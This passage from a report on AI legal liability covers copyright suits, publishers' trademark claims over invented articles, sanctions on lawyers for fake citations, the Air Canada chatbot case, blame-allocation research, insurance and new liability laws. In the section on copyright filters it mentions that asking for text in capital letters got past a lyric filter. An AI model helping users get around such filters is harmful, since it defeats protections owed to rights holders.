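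Lawsuits over training data could affect accuracy indirectly by raising the price of good text. If courts required a license for every news article, some developers would pay and others would use free material instead. A model trained on fewer edited news articles would probably know less. The main American test is a group of cases against OpenAI led by The New York Times. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that publishers in those cases were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and awaiting a decision on fair use.

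### Filters against copied text

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics, sometimes for users who had not asked for them. According to the complaint, a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced much of Don McLean's "American Pie".

In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement on part of the dispute. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate, and the court can settle disagreements. No defamation plaintiff has publicly won a comparable promise about future models. But the agreement mostly prevented Anthropic from dropping guardrails it already had. Lee later refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued.

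A filter of this kind can work as follows:

1. The company divides each protected text into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and stores a compact fingerprint of each run.
2. As the model writes, software compares its latest ten words with the stored fingerprints.
3. If they match, the software rejects the tenth word and takes the model's next choice. Alternatively, it stops the answer or tells the model to summarize.

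Replacing words can turn a correct quotation into a wrong one. If *Pride and Prejudice* were still in copyright and a user asked for its opening sentence, the filter would let through "It is a truth universally acknowledged that a single" and reject "man". The model might write "gentleman" and continue correctly for nine more words, until the filter rejected "want". The user would read that a single gentleman in possession of a good fortune must be in need of a wife. If the answer were still in quotation marks, the filter would have caused a misquotation.

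A company can avoid spoiling quotations by stopping the answer or by filtering only much longer passages. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues tested a filter that replaced words and found that users could also evade it easily, for example by asking for text in capital letters. Word replacement is therefore a poor choice even for a company that cares only about copyright. Companies rarely publish the details of their filters, so it is hard to say how often the filters spoil quotations.

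In Germany, filtering a model's output may not be enough to comply with copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing the lyrics in the model, where simple prompts could extract them, and by displaying them in ChatGPT. A filter hides the stored lyrics without removing them. To comply fully, a developer would have to get a license or train models that memorize less. The second option would be a design change, but its purpose would be to prevent copying rather than errors.

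GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court rejected this claim but held OpenAI liable for copying the lyrics.

OpenAI also has a filter for books and news. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. That is about 1 in 830,000. The count comes from OpenAI's own expert and depends on how long a passage must be to count as verbatim, but it suggests that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles.

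The same technology could check that quoted words appear in the source a system names before the system displays them. OpenAI may already have had much of what this requires. In July 2026 the news organizations accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools for finding their text in its training data and in ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The copyright claims give OpenAI a reason to block accurate quotations with such a tool, but not to correct inaccurate ones.

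In the *Concord* case in 2025, Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format a reference to a real academic article for an expert's testimony. Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, an error that a filter against copied lyrics would not have caught. The lawyers did not notice it, and the magistrate judge struck out part of the testimony.

### Publishers' names on invented text

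The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that a model had cited a nonexistent Times article from January 2020 linking orange juice to a type of cancer. The Daily News and seven sister newspapers sued four months later. They said that ChatGPT had falsely credited the Chicago Tribune with recommending an infant lounger that its maker had recalled after babies died, and The Denver Post with research showing that smoking cures asthma.

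These errors could injure readers, but the newspapers sued over the injury to themselves. *Journalistic Implications of AI*, a law review article, explains their argument that false citations make them look like careless reporters and so damage the value of their names. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, offers two main kinds of claim:

| | Infringement and false designation of origin | Dilution |
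|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must own | A valid trademark | A trademark famous among the general public |
| What the defendant must have done | Used it in commerce without consent | Used it in commerce after it became famous |
| Likely effect | Consumers are confused about who made or approved the text | The name becomes less distinctive or loses reputation |

A plaintiff does not have to show that the company was careless to win a copyright or trademark claim. OpenAI beat Walters's defamation suit partly with evidence of its efforts to reduce hallucinations, which would be much less useful here. As with defamation, a general warning would do little to help readers spot a false attribution.

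The fullest ruling so far came in a suit by 14 publishers, including Forbes, The Guardian and Politico, against Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mostly to businesses. Its Command model can look up web pages before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The publishers say that with retrieval off, Command often made up an article when asked for a particular one. When asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the October 7 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, it mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

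Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the trademark claims in her *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cohere had argued that customers pay for access to the model, not for individual answers, so it had not used the publishers' names in commerce. McMahon replied that the names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers. Cohere also argued that the publishers had not identified anyone who was actually confused. McMahon did not require them to do so at such an early stage, because the names in Command's answers were identical to the real trademarks.

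Cohere's best argument was that it used a publisher's name only to identify what the user had asked for. American law allows this under the doctrine of nominative fair use, as long as the use does not suggest sponsorship or endorsement. The publishers answered that by this logic anyone could use the Chanel name to identify handbags Chanel had not made. Judge McMahon agreed and called their complaint "a classic passing-off claim", though she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

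Dilution claims have depended more on whether a trademark is famous than on hallucination. Ziff Davis, which owns dozens of websites, accused OpenAI of diluting seven of its trademarks. In his *Opinion & Order* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein accepted only Mashable, which had 12.9 million visitors a month, fewer than at least one of the sites he rejected. He accepted it because Ziff Davis had described the Mashable trademark itself as famous, but had described the others only as well-known brands. Better drafting might have saved some of the other claims, but a small newspaper or specialist journal has little hope of meeting the fame requirement however well its lawyers write.

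Perplexity, whose search product answers questions with links to its sources, makes a similar argument about the Times's product-review site, Wirecutter, and its sports publication, The Athletic. In its motion to dismiss (Perplexity, 2026), it contends that both are famous only within their fields, though the Times credits The Athletic with about 12 million subscribers. Perplexity also notes that the Times gave only two examples of hallucinations, one involving each of these publications and none involving The New York Times itself. According to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), the publishers responded in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for its own system's outputs. The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

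No American court has yet decided whether an AI company is liable for a false attribution of this kind:

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daily News and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Dilution claims can proceed because the newspapers' names are plausibly famous |
| August 2025 | Dow Jones v. Perplexity | The case can stay in New York; no decision on trademarks |
| November 2025 | Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | Early versions of an image generator infringed by producing fake watermarks |
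| November 2025 | Advance and others v. Cohere | Claims over invented articles can proceed |
| December 2025 | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Dilution claim can proceed for one name out of seven |
| April 2026 | Britannica v. OpenAI | Case paused until the court rules on the older OpenAI cases |
| August 2026 | The Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Dilution claims dismissed after the publishers gave them up |

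Getty's British case against Stability AI went to trial. Stability AI's image generator sometimes put distorted versions of Getty's watermarks on pictures that Getty had not supplied, falsely suggesting that Getty was their source. Barry Sookman's *Trademark infringement and AI* (2025) compares the ruling with the one against Cohere. The infringement was limited to a few examples from older versions of the model, so the ruling put little pressure on Stability AI to change the current one.

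In August 2026, the publishers abandoned their dilution claims against OpenAI before any court had examined how often ChatGPT invented articles under their names. This may be the most important event in these suits. The Times and the Daily News group cannot bring the claims again, but Ziff Davis can still bring claims about newer models, including GPT-5. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the orders.

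Money may explain the decision. Martínez-Olguín's order gives $750 per work as the usual minimum award for copyright infringement, and the plaintiff does not have to prove a loss. If all 10.8 million works in the OpenAI cases qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. A dilution claim requires evidence about fame and reputation and would probably add little to that sum. Publishers in this position can reasonably drop the dilution claim, which concerns accuracy, and keep the copyright claim.

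Discovery in the Perplexity cases has also not shown how often the company's answers misrepresent their sources. In March 2026, a judge denied Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, access to documents on how Perplexity measures and improves its product's performance, according to Weld (2026), in *Publishers Can't Get Performance Docs From Perplexity*. Those documents might have shown the rate of such errors.

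Britannica sued Perplexity in September 2025 over made-up content presented under Britannica's trademarks, and later sued OpenAI. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains that the OpenAI suit also covers undisclosed omissions, where ChatGPT shows an incomplete version of an entry beside Britannica's name. No court has ruled on this broader theory. If one accepted it, companies would have a reason to mark where they had shortened a source.

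### What a company can do about false attributions

The *Cohere* plaintiffs say the Command model copied their articles, including some behind paywalls, when retrieval was on and generated fake ones when it was off. Cohere therefore cannot satisfy the publishers just by making Command look up every article.

Command could summarize the facts in new words and link to the original. McMahon confirmed that anyone may repeat the facts in a news story, though she let the publishers challenge summaries that followed their articles too closely. When retrieval is off, Command could decline to supply a particular article. This design change would reduce hallucinations for every publisher, and it should be fairly simple to make, because a request for a named article is easier to recognize than a false sentence in a long answer.

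An easier way to avoid a trademark claim is to leave out the publisher's name. Readers would then get the same invented text without a source to check it against. Perplexity is unlikely to do this, because links to sources are one of its main selling points. A general-purpose chatbot could do so more easily.

Under trademark law, a link that correctly identifies a Times article is probably lawful, as Perplexity argues, but a false one may not be. Unlike the copyright claims, the trademark claims therefore give a company that wants to keep citing sources a reason to check them.

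### Did licensing improve citations?

Many publishers now license their work to AI companies, but lawsuits were only part of the reason. OpenAI made deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, before the Times sued. News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in May 2024 and sued Perplexity five months later. In July 2024, soon after Forbes accused it of copying and threatened legal action, Perplexity had launched a program to share advertising revenue with publishers. The threat of a suit is a more likely cause of that program.

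A license can improve citations by giving the AI company a clean, current copy of each article and permission to display parts of it. Many of the deals also promise links to the publisher. But a license settles the copyright problem whether or not the citations are accurate. In its motion, Perplexity cites its publishers' program as evidence that it does not encourage infringement, and it does not have to show that the program made any answer more accurate.

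Licensing may also make false attributions more believable. McMahon thought readers were especially likely to accept Command's fabrications as genuine because the publishers had announced deals with other AI companies. A reader who knows that The Guardian supplies articles to OpenAI has less reason to doubt an article that a chatbot attributes to the newspaper.

The best-known test of citations found no clear benefit from licensing. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15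 of its answers.

Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts and gave no link for it. Ten excerpts are too few for a firm conclusion about one newspaper, and companies have since replaced all the models tested. The task was also unusual, since people rarely paste a paragraph into a chatbot to ask where it came from.

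Two studies by broadcasters asked AI assistants ordinary questions about the news. In February 2025 the BBC reported that 13% of the quotations that four assistants attributed to its articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Hallucination is a likelier explanation than copyright filters, whose effect the study did not test. That October the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 2,700 answers and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of them.

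In the larger study, Google's Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were each below 25%. By the time of the test, publishers had sued the makers of those three products over false attributions, but apparently had not sued Google over them. This difference is weak evidence that the suits improved citations, because Perplexity had built its product around citations before any publisher sued it, and the study has no figures from before the suits for ChatGPT or Copilot.

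## Who bears the cost of an AI error

Publishers can sue a developer directly, but most people who lose money through an AI error are further removed. They used a tool themselves, or they dealt with a business that had bought one. People who pay for an error have a reason to prevent the next one, but they can do little unless they can change the system or pressure its developer.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

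A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every case it cites, even if software found it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent American example, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases* is a list, kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, of court decisions from around the world in which someone relied on material invented by AI. The list had 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data, reports that it had 1,455 by May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, of which 1,492 came from the United States.

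Most of these entries do not involve lawyers. Of the American entries, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 concern lawyers, and some record only a warning rather than a sanction. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October. This rise does not show that the tools got worse, since more lawyers now use them, judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

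Most penalties are small. Among the 158 lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. Suspension is a heavier penalty. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer whose false citations had already led the judge to end the case must also pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly.

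A lawyer can't retrain a model but can check its output or buy a better tool. Specialist legal tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products. Roughly 30 to 40 of the American lawyer entries name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel.

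The vendors responded by building in citation checks:

- In September 2025 Thomson Reuters gave its Westlaw service a way to find unverifiable citations in other people's documents, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025). Clearbrief, a smaller company, followed in December with a report that documents the check.
- In May 2026 LexisNexis added a feature that flags citations it cannot find in its own collection, as LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) describes.
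- Thomson Reuters then rebuilt CoCounsel so that every citation links to a source the lawyer can open, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.
- In September 2026 Filevine launched a checker that also looks for altered quotations and misdescribed cases, Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports.

These are design changes because they apply to every document a customer checks, although they catch the model's errors instead of preventing them. The sanctions probably caused much of this work, even though lawyers, not vendors, paid them. Clearbrief's founder, Jacqueline Schafer, said the company built its report to give law firm partners "what courts are demanding". *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) makes a similar case for Thomson Reuters, as does LexisNexis' *The Next Era of Legal AI Will Be Defined by Trust*. All three companies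 are selling products, but a sales pitch based on fear of sanctions works only if customers feel that fear. Better models alone would not explain a product like Clearbrief's report, which is meant to prove that somebody checked the document.

Lawyers are unusually well placed to press software vendors for more reliable AI. They buy research software year after year, they can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and courts publish rulings that describe their mistakes.

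According to LawNext, LexisNexis's check appears to confirm only that a case exists, not that it supports the lawyer's argument. Asking one chatbot to check another is no substitute for a proper check. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but 21 of its 23 quotations from cases were still invented. Steptoe thinks current models do much better if the user gives them the full text of each source to compare with the brief.

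People without lawyers make up 59% of the American entries, and few of them are likely to buy professional research software. When a general chatbot gives them a bad citation, they face the consequences themselves, and its developer has little to lose.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused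 the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation against the airline at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. Such a claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot.

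Air Canada also pointed to the page with the correct information. Rivers asked why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. The Munich judges later took much the same view of Google's linked sources. Air Canada's contractual defense failed because the airline described its terms without producing them.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The award was C$20 too low. Rivers made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favor.)

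Air Canada never told the tribunal in *Moffatt* what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's answer may well have come from an outdated script that an employee could have corrected in minutes. Commentators nonetheless often treat the case as one about hallucination.

*Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot* (Belanger, February 2024) found no chatbot on the airline's website in the days after the decision. Air Canada did not confirm that it had removed the chatbot. If it had, the award itself is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the airline had said that its early spending on customer-service AI was much higher than the cost of paying staff to answer simple questions. Mockery of the airline's argument in news reports around the world is a likelier reason. Lawyers told the Vancouver Sun that Air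 Canada might have avoided liability with a warning about errors, so other companies could conclude that they should add a disclaimer.

### How jurors divide the blame

Rivers put all the responsibility on the company, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that jurors may not. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so a juror who blames the system has to shift that blame to someone else before it can affect an award. The paper reports an experiment on where that blame goes.

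The participants were 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the hypotheses were published in advance. Each participant judged two of four accident scenarios. In one, scammers used an AI-cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man passed on an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. In a third, an editor gave an AI system an author's manuscript, which later leaked. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business files whose owner had ignored advice to back them up.

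The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the user and the system itself.
2. They learned that the system could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

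In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one accident. They blamed it more often when its provider had contributed to the harm, in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted files, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. Participants' tendency to see everyday AI systems as having minds explained little of this.

Three participants who started with the same division of fault over the manuscript show what happened next. The last two columns apply their answers to a hypothetical $100,000 loss when the user has no money:

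| | Victim | Provider | User | AI system | Victim collects if each pays only its share | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – | – |
| Participant A, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant B, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Participant C, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 | $75,000 |

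Participant A moved all the system's blame to its provider. B kept the blame on the provider, user and victim in the same proportions to one another, and C treated the provider more leniently than before. Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of blame to the user or victim "leakage". Measured against A's approach, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%). The user alone took on extra fault in 31 of these, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Measured against B's approach, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27%).

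The lower figure is the better measure of a real shift in opinion, since B's relative view of the parties did not change. The higher figure matters if the law should treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer is liable for all of the employee's fault. Even the lower figure may include some noise, because people often change their answers a little and the experiment had no control group that answered the same question twice.

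#### What happened at the fault cut-offs

In many American states, a victim's compensation can depend heavily on whether a share of fault crosses a particular percentage. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing. A common compromise cuts off victims at 50% fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share, from any defendant with some fault. Some states apply it only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. A sympathetic juror could therefore adjust the percentages to get the victim paid.

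After learning of a rule with a cut-off, participants changed their judgments enough to cross it in only 10 of 258 cases, and nine of those changes favored the victim. In the comparison group, whose rules had no cut-offs, 3 of 131 judgments crossed the same lines. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of outcomes on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

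Participants who moved a fault percentage across a threshold did not mention the money. One raised the provider's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the provider had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the description contained no such promise. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier reasoning almost word for word.

#### The case for joint and several liability

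Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when a careless provider and a careless user of generative AI together cause harm that can't be divided between them. Users generally have less money than providers, so victims may not be compensated when blame shifts to a user. The rule would let victims collect from the provider, which would give providers more reason to add safeguards. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. The researchers acknowledge that their rule might slow smaller companies and would not help when blame shifts to the victim.

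They also argue that jurors would not invent fault just to make a rich company pay, but their evidence for this is weaker. The estimated effect of ordinary joint and several liability was close to zero, but the margin of error includes an increase of up to 7.5 points. For the 51% version, it includes an increase of almost 15 points. The participants also worked alone online, without lawyers, other jurors or a real injured person.

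In the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million compensation, but joint and several liability could have made it pay the full amount. That would have put more pressure on Tesla, but the increase would have depended on the driver's lack of money, not on how bad Autopilot's design was. For some discrimination claims, a 2026 Colorado law instead makes developers and deployers of automated decision systems each liable according to their relative fault.

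### Contract terms

Contracts often determine in advance who will pay for an error. Arbitration clauses, like the one that took Battle's claim against Microsoft out of court, keep the evidence private and make small claims hard to combine. Law firms have sometimes used such clauses against companies by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees for each.

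A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. For years, OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the past 12 months, whichever is more. Caps in business contracts can matter just as much. Suppose an airline pays a developer $60,000 a year for a chatbot whose errors cost the airline $1.5 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the developer pays at most 4% of the loss. The airline bears the rest, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

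*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) found broad waivers in the terms of several sellers of AI legal services, including DoNotPay. The companies called their products "legal information" or "self-help", though they in effect gave legal advice. Their customers are often people who cannot afford a lawyer, and so are least able to tell whether the waiver is valid.

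An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Many software contracts make business customers indemnify the developer if an outsider sues over how they used the product. For copyright claims, large developers have agreed to indemnify their customers instead. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend business customers sued over text its AI assistants had generated, as long as they left its safety filters on, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises that year. These promises give the developers a financial reason to make the filters work. They do not cover a customer whose chatbot gives false information, so the customer bears that cost unless it can negotiate better terms, which an airline might manage but a small shop that clicks "accept" on the standard contract cannot.

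None of these terms bind a stranger such as Wolf River Electric, which had not agreed to anything when it complained about Google's summaries.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

An insurer that pays for a company's errors has a reason to insist on fewer of them. It could test a system before covering it, charge less for a lower error rate, require the company to pay the first part of each loss, and cancel the policy if the system's performance got worse. Amir and colleagues propose such a scheme for AI legal services, with agreed error thresholds and quick payments to users who would never manage to sue.

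Insurance could help most where the company has little money. For example, a legal-advice start-up with $1 million in assets might face a 10% chance each year of a systematic error that would cost its users $5 million in total. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would reduce the chance to 4%. The start-up can lose no more than it owns, so the safeguard would save it an expected $60,000 a year, and it would not buy it. An insurer covering the whole $5 million would save an expected $300,000 a year. If the premium reflected that saving, the start-up would buy the safeguard.

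The scheme works only if the insurer is able and willing to measure the risk. Anaesthetists' insurers shared the files that showed what was going wrong, while the insurers of company directors mostly just charged risky firms more. AI risk is hard to price because developers replace models every few months, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

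Many insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. Berkley's broader wording for professional and directors' policies can exclude almost any loss connected with AI.

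A company is still liable for AI errors that its insurance excludes. A large company must pay for them itself, which may give it more reason to prevent them than it had under an old general policy whose price took no account of AI. A deployer that loses its cover may also demand an indemnity or test results from the developer. Without cover, though, the start-up with $1 million again cannot pay more than it has, so injured users may receive very little.

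Cyber insurance gives some grounds for optimism. Insurers began excluding data breaches from general policies in the 2010s and sold separate cover instead. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many refused to insure companies without basic protections such as a second login step. Specialist AI cover is at an earlier stage. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies in 2025 that can pay out when an AI system performs below an agreed level, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own standard. These insurers have a direct reason to measure accuracy, but exclusions will lead to safer AI systems only if enough companies buy such cover.

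### The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will put more of the cost on developers by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A contract cannot limit that liability toward the injured person, so a $100 cap would not limit such a claim.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

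- death and injury, including medically recognized damage to mental health
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data not used for work

The EU's Product Liability Directive would cover many of the injuries in the suits against OpenAI, if similar ones happened in Europe, but not Moffatt's airfare or the lawyers' fines. Its preamble states that information is not a product. Companies will probably argue that a wrong answer is information, while claimants will blame the software that produced it, much as American plaintiffs challenge a chatbot's design rather than its words.

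A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's labeling, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. A warning can therefore help the manufacturer, but it does not decide the case. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a claimant could not win just by showing that a developer had a more accurate model available.

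The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a product. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused any injury typical of that defect.

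A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. For example, a patient with epilepsy might have a seizure after following a chatbot's schedule for reducing medication. If proving exactly why the model wrote the schedule were excessively difficult, the patient could instead show that a defect was likely, and the court would presume one. The company could then try to rebut the presumption with its own tests, which would reward a company that had tested thoroughly.

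The directive also addresses part of the problem the mock jurors revealed. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the company still owes the victim the full amount. Blaming another user would therefore not reduce the award, although blaming the victim could. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect from any of them.

Manufacturers may escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. They generally can't argue that the defect appeared after release if it came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control. This gives developers a reason to keep repairing a system after they sell it.

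The new rules do not apply to products already on the market by December 8. They also depend on national legislation, which only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed by August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Until a country passes its legislation, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

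### California and Congress

A California law, AB 316, addresses the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. OpenAI can therefore still use its main defenses in the Raine case, that ChatGPT did not cause the death and that Adam broke the company's rules.

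The law bars a defense that few well-advised companies would use anyway, and it does not tell jurors what to do with the fault they would have assigned to the AI system. To keep them from assigning it to the victim instead, a judge would probably need to instruct them that the company is responsible for what its system did.

Competing bills in Congress would place the cost on different parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their tool to serve a client, provided the developers publish technical information about the model. The professional would remain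 responsible, as lawyers already are for invented citations, so any pressure on developers to improve accuracy would have to come from professionals' choice of tools.

A third group of proposals would override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome and to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models.

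Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026, and pending bills expire when the new Congress convenes in January. Nguyen and colleagues noted in November that no American jurisdiction had enacted strict liability for AI products.

The effect of a federal override on private suits would depend on its wording. A ban on state "AI regulations" might still allow ordinary negligence claims. Under *Cipollone*, the broader wording of the 1969 cigarette act blocked some damages claims too. If Congress used similar language for AI and required only a standard warning, developers could gain similar protection without making their systems more accurate.

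## Whether AI systems have become more accurate, and why

Companies sued over AI errors have published few error rates from before and after a complaint. Independent testers put the same questions to every major model, so their results are more useful for judging whether lawsuits have had an effect. Those results show a large improvement during 2026, but the companies whose models improved most are not consistently the ones under the most legal pressure.

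### What a hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives each model hard factual questions about fields such as law, health, business and software, without letting it look anything up. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, give a partial answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for this test, defines the hallucination rate as

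wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Correct answers do not enter the formula. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so a model with a rate of 50% is not wrong half the time. The firm's published scores for October 2026 imply these results per 100 questions, after rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
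|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Other tests use different formulas, so the results can look contradictory. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and gives wrong answers to the other 20. It is wrong 2% of the time, but its rate under the Artificial Analysis formula is 100% because it never declined to answer.

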